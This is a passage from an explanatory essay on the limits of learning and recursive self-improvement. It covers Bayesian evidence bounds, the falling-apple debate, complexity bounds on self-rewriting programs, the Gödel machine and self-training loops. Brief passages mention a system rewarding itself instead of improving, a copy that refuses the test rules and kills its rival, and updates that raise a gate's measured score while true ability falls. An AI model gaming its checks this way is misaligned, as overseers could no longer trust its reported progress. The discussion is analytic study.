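In an easier version, a random table determined how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others. When the researchers hid part of the table, the networks learned to read the visible part and estimate the hidden part from the sequence itself, even though the program that generated the sequences never had to estimate anything.

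The order of the data can also make inference necessary. It is easy to work out the final position of a chess game from its moves, but much harder to work out the moves from the final position. When networks with a large enough budget had to predict the position first and then the moves, both the randomness and the structure were greater than with the same games in the usual order. After further training on 50,000 new examples, the two kinds of network were about equally good at chess puzzles, but the one trained on the reversed games was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

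A bigger computing budget usually lets a network extract more structure, but not always. In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, and others wrote out the row after every four steps. With small budgets the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose at first as the budget grew. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned to run the rule itself, which takes only a short program, whereas the direct ones relied on a growing collection of travelling patterns and collisions. AlphaZero's network is a similar substitute for a short program that would choose better moves by checking every line of play, but would take too long to run.

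### Is the structure useful?

Epiplexity counts all structure, whether or not it helps with any particular task. There is some evidence that structure learned from one source can help with another. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* describes a model trained only on the output of randomly generated computations. The model predicted better than chance on each of six simple datasets that it had never seen.

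The evidence for language is mixed. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated data by running cellular automata on 12 × 12 grids. Each cell had ten possible values, and each run used a randomly chosen neural network as its rule. They trained language models on 164 million tokens of this data before showing them any text. This lowered the models' perplexity on text (two to the power of the average log loss) by up to 6%, and the models learned up to 1.6 times as fast. It also worked better than first training them on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

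Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced a 5.4% improvement but found that it depended on the networks' starting values. When the numbers that represent each token started at smaller random values, the models trained only on text improved more than the others, and the gap closed. When all the models used the same total computation, training on data from cellular automata never reduced loss on new text more than training on ordinary text did, even if the text-only models had to reread the same 100 million tokens. Adding automaton data to a fixed amount of text helped with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage disappeared by a billion. The models also lost what they had learned from the automata once they started training on text.

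An epiplexity figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the type of model and the amount of data used to measure it. Finzi and colleagues mostly measured transformers, and another design might learn structure in data that is effectively random to a transformer. Their chess result probably depends on the type of model. They prove that if a short program can quickly undo a change to the data, the change adds almost nothing to the total of structure and randomness, because a predictor can undo it and work with the original. A few lines of code can restore the original order of a game's moves and final position, so the extra difficulty of the reversed games comes from making the networks predict everything from left to right.

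More examples allow a learner to pick out finer patterns. For a trillion tokens and neural networks of unlimited size, Finzi and colleagues' formula gives about 90 billion bits of structure in text and about 5 billion in small images. These figures assume a particular way of learning. They note that with vastly more computing, a much shorter program might model the same data by simulating the basic laws of physics.

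### What a learner still can't gain

Computation can't answer questions that a learner's rules and data leave open, even when the learner is bounded. A Go program can learn the best reply to an opening from self-play, but not whether next week's opponent tends to panic when short of time. On questions like the one about the opponent, the data processing inequality applies in full to bounded learners, and they will often learn less from their data than it allows.

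A bounded learner can gain answers that the rules and data already settle but that it hasn't yet had time to work out. It can also store the results, as AlphaGo Zero did in its network, and use them to work out more. Any real learner can therefore gain information without new data, unless we count only information that unlimited thinking couldn't have supplied.

A learner with too little memory can appear to have too little evidence. Suppose a lamp lights when an odd number of switches in some secret group are on. With n switches, slightly more than n random trials are usually enough to identify the group, but solving the resulting equations in the ordinary way takes about n² bits of memory. Finzi and colleagues cite a proof by Ran Raz that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than n² needs exponentially many trials. Two learners with the same reasoning ability can therefore need very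 different amounts of evidence because one has more memory.

Yudkowsky argued in the MIRI reply that human civilisation also taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", since we didn't learn from aliens. This describes mathematics well, because people start with axioms and spend centuries working out what follows. It describes physics less well, because physicists didn't start with the rules of nature and had to measure quantities such as the charge of the electron.

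## How much evidence an ideal reasoner needs

Better reasoning could have reduced the number of measurements physicists needed, but not to zero. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities from new evidence, sets a minimum for every mind.

### The minimum in bits

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence e,

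odds of H after e = odds of H before e × P(e | H) / P(e | not H),

where P(e | H) is the probability of seeing e if H is true. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, takes the logarithm of both sides, so that evidence adds up instead of multiplying:

log₂(odds after) = log₂(odds before) + log₂[P(e | H) / P(e | not H)].

The last term is the evidence for H in bits. An observation that is eight times as likely if H is true as if H is false gives three bits.

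Suppose there are 2ᵏ equally probable hypotheses. Each starts with odds of 1 to 2ᵏ − 1, and the base-2 logarithm of those odds is almost exactly −k. Even odds have a logarithm of zero, so raising a hypothesis to even odds takes about k bits of evidence. The derivation assumes nothing about how the reasoner thinks, so better thinking cannot lower the figure.

In an example with k = 20, one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 people in a town left a bloodstain. At first, everyone is equally likely to be the source. A laboratory has several independent tests, each of which always matches the right person and also matches one in 16 of the others. A match therefore provides four bits of evidence.

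| Tests that a person matches | Evidence | Other people who match them all, on average | Probability that this person is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 1,048,575 | About 1 in a million |
| 3 | 12 bits | 256 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 20 bits | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 24 bits | 0.06 | 94% |
| 7 | 28 bits | 0.004 | 99.6% |

Twenty bits give only even odds, because on average one innocent person will also match all five tests. *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* makes the same point about a lottery and warns against stopping at the first ticket that passes an impressive-looking test. With only the five results, even the cleverest detective would be only 50% sure, and reaching 99% would take about 6.6 more bits.

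Twenty bits of evidence can be easy to get. Mark Xu points out that when he tells a stranger his name, the stranger's odds that he is called Mark Xu go from perhaps one in a million to about 20 to 1, which takes roughly 24 bits. But a single yes-or-no answer rules out, on average, at most half of the remaining probability. If the answer will be yes with probability p, a yes rules out 1 − p and a no rules out p, so the expected amount is 2p(1 − p), which is at most a half.

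The minimum is lower for a hypothesis that starts with more than an equal share of the probability, so a well-suited bias reduces the evidence needed. A hypothesis with starting probability w needs about log₂(1/w) bits of evidence to reach even odds, much as a program's length limits the regret of universal induction.

### Data that aren't evidence

Most of the roughly 24 million bits in a million-pixel colour photograph may be useless for settling a 20-bit question. Suppose two theories agree about every pixel but one, which has an 80% chance of being bright under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second. If that pixel is bright, it provides log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits of evidence for the first theory over the second, while every other pixel provides log₂(1) = 0 bits.

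When two theories give the same probability to everything a reasoner can observe, no observation is evidence for one over the other. Suppose a passenger in a small sealed cabin feels her normal weight. The cabin could be standing on the Earth, or it could be in a rocket that is steadily gaining speed in empty space. If she can't distinguish the two with her instruments, her odds stay where they started, however long she thinks. She may prefer one answer because it seems simpler, but that preference was already part of her starting odds. Thinking can suggest a new test, but she still has to run it. For example, the Earth's pull is very slightly weaker at the ceiling than at the floor, and a sensitive enough instrument would detect the difference.

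### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known dispute about this limit is over how far people are from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place in a world where one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, and over a month and a half they spell out a grid of 4,194,304 bits. Scientists have ten years to study it before the next one. They are left with two explanations, which treat the grid as either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a simple computation on cells. The first 128 bits of the second grid are enough for them to choose the picture explanation, and by the fifth grid they can predict almost everything they see.

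Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. It might still rank Newton's theory higher. It might even need only one frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much can be learned from data, and that repeated or irrelevant bits don't count. He thinks people wrongly assume that the limit must be close to what they are used to.

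The story can't support this claim, because its author chose both the message and the outcome. The underlying argument is that the laws of physics are short compared with the data in a video. But that comparison counts raw data, and the amount of evidence in the video could be far smaller.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal made this objection in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He grants that a superintelligence would learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre shift further than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. With a third frame, the superintelligence could detect acceleration. After that, new frames quickly become less useful, because frame 2,001 contains little that the first 2,000 didn't. He adds that higher resolution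 doesn't help much when there is almost nothing to record, so a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on is hardly better than a toy one.

The frames also fit too many theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in it. Two apples falling side by side seem to count against Newton's theory, since they don't visibly move towards each other. Two small apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of two to three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure such a force in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a delicate balance, lead balls of about 160 kilograms, and an enclosure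 to keep out draughts.

Telling general relativity from Newton's theory is harder still. Over a fall of one metre, their predictions differ by roughly a billionth of a metre, too little for any webcam to register. Both theories give practically the same probability to every pixel, so a thousand hours of falling apples would provide almost no evidence for one over the other. As titotal notes, physicists distinguished the theories using precise observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing close to the Sun. He also says that the apple and the grass in his illustrations are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither theory.

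### Considering a theory and believing it

titotal says which claim he is attacking. He takes Yudkowsky to mean that a superintelligence would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a "decently high likelihood" after one frame each of an apple and some grass. He admits that there are other readings. His arguments succeed against this one, but Yudkowsky's words claim less.

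An ideal reasoner using Solomonoff induction considers general relativity before it sees the first frame of video, because it gives some weight to every program. If the theory's description is 30 bits longer than that of Newton's, general relativity starts out about a billion times less probable. That ratio stays the same after any number of frames of a falling apple that both theories predict equally well.

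A real mind can work on only a short list of theories, and Yudkowsky presumably means that general relativity would be on the list. titotal sees no reason to include it when simpler theories explain everything in the frames. A defender could reply that a mind used to the geometry of curved spaces might find general relativity about as simple as Newton's theory. Three frames can't settle which theory is simpler, because simplicity depends on the language used to state the theories. So Yudkowsky could be right about the short list, but general relativity would be on it because of the superintelligence's prior and hardly at all because of the apple.

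Einstein developed general relativity with little direct evidence for it. Zahavy (2026) notes in *LLMs can't jump* that Newton's theory then had only one known anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein was bothered by a clash between theories. Newton's gravity acted directly across a distance, while electricity and magnetism worked through fields that fill space. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a good theorist can find a theory long before the evidence requires it. But the theory of fields rested on decades of experiments with electricity and light, which someone who had seen only an apple would not know about.

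### Getting more out of old data

Better reasoning can't exceed the limit, but it can use more of the available evidence. Laplace's rule, for instance, ignores the order of the coin flips.

By 1915, astronomers had known for decades about a drift in Mercury's orbit, which they blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. In November of that year, as Zahavy recounts, Einstein announced that his new equations gave the right figure for the drift. Suppose the Vulcan theory allowed 512 equally likely sizes for the drift, depending on the planet's mass and position, and general relativity allowed only the observed one. The old measurement would then favour general relativity by nine bits, but nobody could use this evidence until someone had a theory that predicted the figure.

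Gorelik (2023), in *Could Galileo Discover the Law of Universal Gravitation in 1611*, describes a path to Newton's law that he thinks Galileo could have followed with his existing knowledge and skills. If he's right, the data were sufficient more than half a century before Newton published the law, and only the idea was missing. But such a path is much easier to find when one already knows the law.

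Reusing data risks overfitting. The scientists in *That Alien Message* guard against this by showing talented students only the first 32 rows of a grid and testing the students' theories on the other 224. They consider complicated models fitted to the whole grid "probably worthless".

### Choosing the next test

Choosing what to observe gives the largest reduction in the evidence needed. Suppose an underground cable 1,048,576 millimetres long, or just over a kilometre, has a single break. An engineer can test whether the signal reaches any given point. Finding the break to the nearest millimetre is another 20-bit problem. If she always tests the middle of the stretch that could still contain the break, each result halves that stretch. A colleague can't choose where to test and receives results only from random points.

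| Tests | Stretch left with chosen tests | Average stretch left with random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 metres | 300 metres |
| 10 | 1 metre | 175 metres |
| 20 | 1 millimetre | 95 metres |
| 1,000 | – | 2 metres |

To find the exact millimetre, the colleague has to test both ends of it, which takes about 1.6 million random tests on average. He needs no more evidence than the engineer does, but each of her tests gives her a full bit, and most of his give him none. Once he has narrowed the break down to two metres, only about one test in 500 falls inside that stretch, and he could have predicted the results of all the others.

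Zhu's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023) gives the general rule for finding a threshold like this one. To reduce its error to a fraction ε, a passive learner needs about 1/ε labelled examples, while one that chooses its examples needs about log(1/ε). Most guarantees of such a large reduction in labels assume simple rules and little noise. Zhu proves that the low-noise assumption is unnecessary if the learner may decline to predict in doubtful cases, for a controlled penalty.

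Choosing questions doesn't always help so much. For someone with a million keys and one lock, each failed try rules out only one key. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, gives conditions under which some question always splits the possibilities fairly evenly, which keeps the number of questions within a constant factor of the minimum. Under those conditions, this remains true even when some answers are wrong. If one in ten of the engineer's results were wrong, each would give her at most 0.53 bits, like the witness's report of the coin toss, and she would need at least about 38 tests on average.

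Working out which questions to ask can also take a great deal of computing. Nowak cites a proof that finding the best sequence of questions is NP-complete, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. The usual shortcut is to ask whichever question splits the remaining possibilities most evenly. Golovin and Krause's *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) proves that this takes, on average, at most (ln(1/p) + 1)² times as many questions as the best strategy, where p is the starting probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 2²⁰ equally likely hypotheses, that factor is about 220, so the guarantee is weak, even though the shortcut is perfect for the cable. Golovin and Krause also warn that a learner that chooses its examples carelessly can need more of them than a passive one, because the chosen examples are not a fair sample.

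A learner that is short of computing time can need more evidence because it runs worse tests. The evidence claim avoids this problem only by assuming that the learner has enough time to think before every test.

Experiments can also separate theories that passive observation can't. Suppose two genes are always active together. Either one may switch on the other, and both explanations can predict the same records. A biologist can tell them apart by switching off one gene and watching the other. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculate how many experiments it takes to map all the causes and effects among N variables. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, the worst case takes N − 1 experiments. If each can randomise any number at once, log₂(N) + 1 are enough. For 1,024 genes, that is 11 experiments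 instead of 1,023. The result assumes no hidden causes, no feedback loops and no bias in how the researchers select their sample.

All these methods start from a given list of hypotheses and possible tests, but in science somebody has to come up with the list. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) identify this as the critical skill missing from AI in physics. They find that prominent recent systems predict very accurately without offering a clear theory, and that AI still cannot ask the right questions, or invent guiding principles and the tests that could prove a theory wrong.

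Even a mind with that skill has to wait for results. If each test of the cable takes a day, the engineer needs 20 days, even if she thinks a thousand times faster. With more equipment, she could test 1,023 evenly spaced points on the first day and another 1,023 within the remaining metre on the second. She would finish in two days but need about a hundred times as many tests. Some experiments can't be sped up this way. The astronomers who first checked whether the Sun bends starlight as Einstein predicted had to wait for an eclipse.

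## Mathematical limits on programs that rewrite themselves

Some arguments against recursive self-improvement concern a *closed* system, which rewrites itself repeatedly without any input, not even coin tosses. Because nothing enters the system after the first program, we can calculate how much complexity later versions can add. A system that runs experiments is not closed, since it keeps taking in new data.

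### How much a million rewrites can add

Suppose a program P₁ prints a second program P₂, which prints P₃, and so on. To reproduce the nth program, one needs only P₁, the number n, and a short fixed instruction to keep running each program's output until the nth appears. Together these describe Pₙ completely, so its Kolmogorov complexity K satisfies

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c.

The number n takes about log₂ n bits to write, the next term is the number of bits needed to mark where n ends, and c is the length of the instruction. For the millionth program, n adds about 20 bits and the end marker about 9. If the complexity of P₁ is a million bits, a million rewrites can raise it by about 0.003%, apart from c. A system that reads one megabyte of text can take in up to eight million bits, so the limit matters only while the system stays closed.

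Matt Mahoney drafted a formal model of recursive self-improvement in 2008. In his model, a goal is a function that scores every possible output. A program has the goal if, from some point on, extra running time never lowers its score and always raises it eventually. A self-improving program prints a version that improves on it, which prints a further improvement, and so on forever. According to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth version is "not greater than O(log n)". For large n, it is at most a fixed multiple of log n, with the complexity of the first version counted as a constant. Yampolskiy takes the bound to imply that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

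In an earlier mailing-list message, *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), Mahoney made the stronger claim that a Turing machine can't output a machine more complex than itself. Peter de Blanc found a counterexample, which Thomas McCabe (2008) quotes in a reply. A machine prints a copy of itself with the model number raised by one, and each copy does the same. The descendants are all different, and only finitely many programs are no more complex than the original. So somewhere in the line, a machine must print one more complex than itself. The growing model number accounts for the log n in the bound, but it doesn't make the machines more capable.

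Mahoney's idea of self-improvement was also narrow. He wanted to count only systems that know their goal, can test their own progress towards it, and use no information beyond what they had at the start. This excludes machine learning, human education and evolution. Denis (2008), a list member, quotes a message in which Mahoney conceded that his definitions didn't distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program with a goal. Denis had argued that a program and its data aren't really different, so rewriting is "only an illusion". On that view, P₂ is just something P₁ computes along the way.

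### Simple programs can be powerful

The bound would rule out self-improvement only if better programs had to be more complex. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes a thread by a Twitter user who argued that they do. The user reasoned that a program that predicts more of the world must express more of the world's complexity, so a better successor would be more complex than its parent, and no parent could produce one.

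The premise is false. A comment on the post compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measurements and draws straight lines between them. The other calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity, and is both simpler and more accurate. The post itself adds that a flawed reasoner can be extremely complex, because a full description of it has to include its mistakes.

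McCabe pointed out that a billion personal computers have roughly the same complexity as one, though together they can do far more. Yudkowsky takes the point further in *Complexity and Intelligence* by imagining a 400-bit program that, with unlimited memory, simulates a universe in which life evolves and civilisations spread between galaxies. However much these civilisations learn, the whole simulation still has a complexity of 400 bits, far fewer than it would take to specify a single human brain.

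Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. Another comment on *Contra Anton* compares AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games. The two programs differ only in the few characters that set the number of games, so their complexity is almost the same if the random numbers come from a fixed seed. But only the second is already able to play well. The bound therefore barely reflects the improvement from those games, which is the kind of gain a bounded learner can make by thinking.

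### What a closed system can't be sure to learn

The bound puts a figure on the earlier conclusion from Legg's theorem that upgrading a predictor by a fixed rule hardly extends what it is guaranteed to learn. A comment on *Contra Anton* puts the two results side by side, and the figure is an inference from them. If the mth program in a closed chain can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, then

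n < K(Pₘ) + c ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ m + 2 log₂ log₂ m + c′,

where c and c′ are constants. The first step is Legg's theorem and the second is the rewriting bound. A million rewrites therefore raise the ceiling on what the system is guaranteed to learn by only about 29 bits.

The two results define complexity differently, so the step needs checking. The rewriting bound uses the number of bits needed to print a program's text, whereas Legg uses the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. The difference is harmless for the last program in the chain, because a program that prints its text can be made to run it with a fixed number of extra bits. But it matters for the first program. P₁ might make simple predictions, such as always 0, while its text includes a long, complex table that it never uses and that P₂ could use to learn far more. So K(P₁) in the formula has to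 be the complexity of the text.

Legg's predictors only read a string of bits and guess the next one, while a program in the chain also has to print its successor. A short wrapper can separate the two tasks, so this difference changes only the constant. However, Legg's theorem covers only predictors that always answer, so it would not apply to a version that sometimes failed to answer.

A system could instead rewrite itself in response to the sequence it is predicting. It would no longer be closed, but the same limit would apply. The whole process, including the rewrites, is one fixed procedure for turning the bits so far into a guess, and its complexity is at most that of P₁ plus a constant. To exceed the limit, the system would need information from another source.

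The ceiling also doesn't determine how much a given system actually learns. Yudkowsky makes this point about a similar limit on the halting problem, writing that he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine with 500 states solved the problem for all machines with up to 50 states. He also doubts that observing the world would help much with mathematics, since a closed system with unlimited memory could simulate every experience it might have, along with its own reactions. A system mainly learns from observation which of the possible worlds it is in.

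### The Gödel machine

Mahoney also argued in his 2008 message that an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy turns this into a short proof. Suppose a program can't solve problem X, but it rewrites itself and the new version can. The rewriting was then part of the solution, so the original program could solve X, which contradicts the assumption. Yudkowsky compares the reasoning to the claim that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". The proof shows only that X was within what Bostrom calls the program's indirect reach. The new version may still solve X in a second, while the old one could solve it only by first building the new version.

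Testing a successor is difficult, though. A few days after his first message, Mahoney (2008) suggested using problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. He also suggested that a parent could play chess against a slightly altered copy of itself, and the loser would die. But he noted that the copy might not accept the rules, and might kill its opponent after losing its queen. Once the players had solved chess, there would also be nothing left to improve. Factoring avoids that problem because the numbers can always get larger, but nobody has proved that it is hard.

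The *Gödel machine*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, relies on proofs instead of tests. In *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, Schmidhuber explains that the machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful. It searches systematically for proofs from axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and the utility function it is meant to maximise.

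A change counts as useful only if the proof shows that making it now has a higher expected utility than keeping the old code, which would go on searching for other changes. A small improvement that blocked a larger one might therefore fail this test. Every change the machine makes is optimal in this sense.

The machine may still perform badly, and it may never change. If it can't find a proof in reasonable time that some rewrite is useful, it keeps running its first program, and Hutter's algorithm shows how long a search through proofs can take. The optimality is also relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the axioms misdescribe the hardware, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a disastrous change.

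### No gate can be right every time

A gate that didn't require proof could accept more improvements. However, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The paper defines a gate as any program that compares a current program with a proposed replacement and always halts with a verdict. In existing AI systems, test suites and automated reviewers serve as gates.

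The proof needs only a simple score, which is 1 if a program halts with output 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program prints 0, so its score is 0. As in the earlier proof about halting, the proposed replacement runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. If the gate accepts it, it prints 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, it prints 1 and would have been an improvement. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.

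Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can correctly answer a question about what a program computes for every possible program, unless the answer is always the same. Once we fix the current program, "Does this replacement score higher?" is such a question.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out the easier task of finding a single improvement in a list of proposals that contains at least one. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can always do this either, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Their generator offers one candidate that prints 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, and every other proposal is the current program.

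A gate that tosses coins faces the same limit if it must be right at least two thirds of the time on every input. An ordinary gate could work through all the possible tosses, take the more likely verdict, and always be right. Hiding the gate's code makes the candidate it misjudges harder to write, but that candidate still exists.

Moser and colleagues say that a gate that consults a person falls outside their theorems because it isn't a computable procedure. But if brains are computable and the person always gives an answer, the gate and the person together form a computable procedure, so the theorems apply to them.

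A gate can avoid letting in bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. The Gödel machine avoids bad changes if its axioms are true, but it misses infinitely many improvements. To prove that a replacement beats the current program on this score, it must prove that the current program scores 0. Some programs score 0 because they run for ever without printing anything, and no sound proof system can prove this of all of them.

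The impossibility no longer holds if the gate sets computable limits in advance on the number of proposals, the time to generate each one and the time to run it. The gate can then try every proposal and pick one that scores higher within those limits. The candidate that runs the gate is no longer a problem, because the gate takes longer than the time it allows each candidate. This candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

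### Rising scores and falling ability

Under these limits, however, the gate measures only what a program can do in the time allowed. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this measured score and lower the true one. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Correct within the time limit (measured score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Correct in total (true score) |
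|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one slow answer and ruins another. The gate accepts all five updates because it had already counted each ruined answer as a failure. No program in the series refers to the gate or tries to deceive it.

The example shows that such a decline is possible, but not how common it is. If users can't wait longer than the time limit, slow answers are worthless to them and version 5 is the best. Otherwise, the remedy is to repeat the test occasionally with a longer limit, as Moser and colleagues suggest. Version 0 would then score 10 and version 5 only 5.

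### When the rules outgrow the data

A gate can also go wrong because it judges changes on too few examples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study learners that draw independent examples from one fixed source and can change the set of rules they choose from. In the paper, a set's size is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. If a set has a VC dimension of 50, there are 50 examples that some rule in the set will fit whatever their labels are, so a perfect fit to them is no evidence that the rule will label new examples correctly.

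In one of their examples, the learner labels points on a line as plus or minus using the sign of a polynomial. It can raise the polynomial's degree (the highest power of x) by one whenever this increases its utility. Suppose utility measures how well the polynomial fits 100 labeled examples. A polynomial of degree 99 can fit any labels on 100 different points, even labels from coin tosses. The learner could reach that degree through a series of apparent improvements and still do no better than chance on new points.

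Wang and colleagues prove that a system remains guaranteed to learn from enough examples, whatever their source, exactly when the VC dimension of all the rules it could ever reach, taken together, has a fixed limit. Keeping each set of rules along the way small isn't enough. In the earlier example with the numbers from 0 to 18, each set contained only 361 rules, but a learner that can choose any such set after seeing the data can fit any data.

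In their model, the system changes itself only after proving that the change immediately raises its utility. This proof does not prevent overfitting if the utility function rewards a good fit to the data in hand. They instead propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate validation examples by a set margin and keeps the VC dimension below a cap that depends on the amount of data. In standard theory, the excess error is roughly √(d/m), ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of examples. For 100,000 examples, that is about 1% when d is 10 and 10% when d is 1,000.

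A system that exceeds every such cap loses the guarantee that the same amount of data will be enough for every possible source of examples, but it may still learn well. Solomonoff induction has no limit on its VC dimension but still learns every computable sequence, because it can use more data for some sequences than for others. Large neural networks can also fit random labels, but the bias towards simple patterns that Goldblum and colleagues found seems to help them on real data. A self-improving system could therefore enlarge its set of rules safely if it kept a suitable bias, though Wang and colleagues' theorem wouldn't guarantee this.

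### Yampolskiy's obstacles

Yampolskiy collected more than a dozen obstacles to recursive self-improvement in 2015. Some are theorems, while others are analogies or guesses. The main ones are:

| Obstacle | Status | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No program can solve some problems, such as the halting problem | Theorem | All the solvable problems |
| No program can test every other program for intelligence (Rice) | Theorem | Programs designed to be testable |
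| A consistent formal system can't prove that all its theorems are true (Löb) | Theorem | Trusting a successor for other reasons |
| Complexity grows by at most about log n in a closed chain | Theorem | Speed, ability and outside data |
| No search for better minds beats blind search on average (no free lunch) | Theorem | Searches that use knowledge of the problem |
| Some problems have no efficient solution if P and NP differ | Unproved but widely believed | Easy cases and approximate answers |
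| Matter, energy and the speed of light limit computing | Physics | Everything below those limits |
| A mind may be too complex to understand itself | Conjecture | Understanding it part by part |
| Intelligence may not bring skill at designing intelligence | Conjecture | Systems in which it does |
| Undetected errors may build up over many rewrites | Prediction | Better checking |
| A system may reward itself instead of improving | Argument about motives | Other ways of setting goals |

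Before handing over to a successor, a machine that relies on proofs would ideally prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out if the two use the same axioms. The machine could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but the axioms would get weaker with every generation. Yampolskiy also mentions the *procrastination paradox*, in which a system that could make a desirable change just as well later may put it off forever.

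He calls the problem of self-understanding the "Munchausen obstacle", after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and a system might likewise lose the ability to analyse itself as it became more complex. He adds that a program would need all its memory to model itself and would have none left to record the result. But Kleene's theorem shows that a program can access its complete code and work on it. It can't in general find out its own future output without doing the equivalent computation, but it can improve many parts of its code without knowing that output.

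Yampolskiy expects any upper limits to be very far away, so even a finite series of improvements could look like superintelligence to us. He conjectures that all self-improving systems may eventually converge on the same design, the shortest program with the greatest possible intelligence. He notes that this fails if intelligence has no upper limit or if several equally short programs tie for the greatest intelligence.

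The theorems listed don't determine whether, or how quickly, improvements become harder to find. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster, applied to its own code. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. The philosopher David Chalmers based his argument for superintelligence on the opposite assumption, that each increase in intelligence proportionately increases the ability to design the next system.

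## What self-training experiments show

Yampolskiy's example and Chalmers's assumption lead to opposite predictions about self-improvement. Experiments with language models provide some evidence about which prediction is right. In most of them, the model trains on text it wrote itself rather than rewriting its own code.

One round of self-training has three steps:

1. The model writes solutions to a set of problems. In some systems it also writes the problems.
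2. Something selects among the solutions, such as a program that checks the final answers.
3. Training makes the selected solutions more probable, and the new model starts the next round.

Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to an algebra problem and four are right. If a checker keeps those four and the model trains on them, perhaps eight of its next 16 will be right.

Outside information can enter this loop in several ways:

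| What enters | Example | Could unlimited thinking replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Measurements from a laboratory | No |
| A verifier | Running a program to see if it works | Yes, because the program's code determines the result |
| A simulator | A board game that the model plays against itself | Yes, once the model knows the rules |
| People | Ratings of the model's answers | Not if the ratings depend on what people happen to want |

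In some systems the model instead keeps whichever answer it gives most often. Then no outside information enters at the second step.

### Imitating one's own output

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, analyses the simplest closed loop, in which nothing selects and each model learns to imitate the one before. If Q stands for the old model's probabilities and R for the new one's, the new model's expected log loss on the old one's text is

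H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the old model's loss on its own text, and D(Q‖R) is the new model's expected regret against the old one. This regret can't be negative, and it is zero when the new model is an exact copy. Perfect training therefore produces an exact copy, no matter how many rounds are run.

Real training uses a finite sample, and that makes the loop worse. Suppose a model has four words for "large" and uses them equally often, so two random choices differ 75% of the time. It writes 100 examples, and the next model copies the frequencies in that sample. By luck, one word might turn up 31 times and another 19 times. A word that ever drops to zero can't come back. If V is the chance that two choices differ and N is the number of examples, then on average

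new V = (1 − 1/N) × old V.

With 100 examples per round, V falls on average from 75% to about 27% after 100 rounds and to 0.5% after 500. Eventually only one word is left, and which one it is depends on chance.

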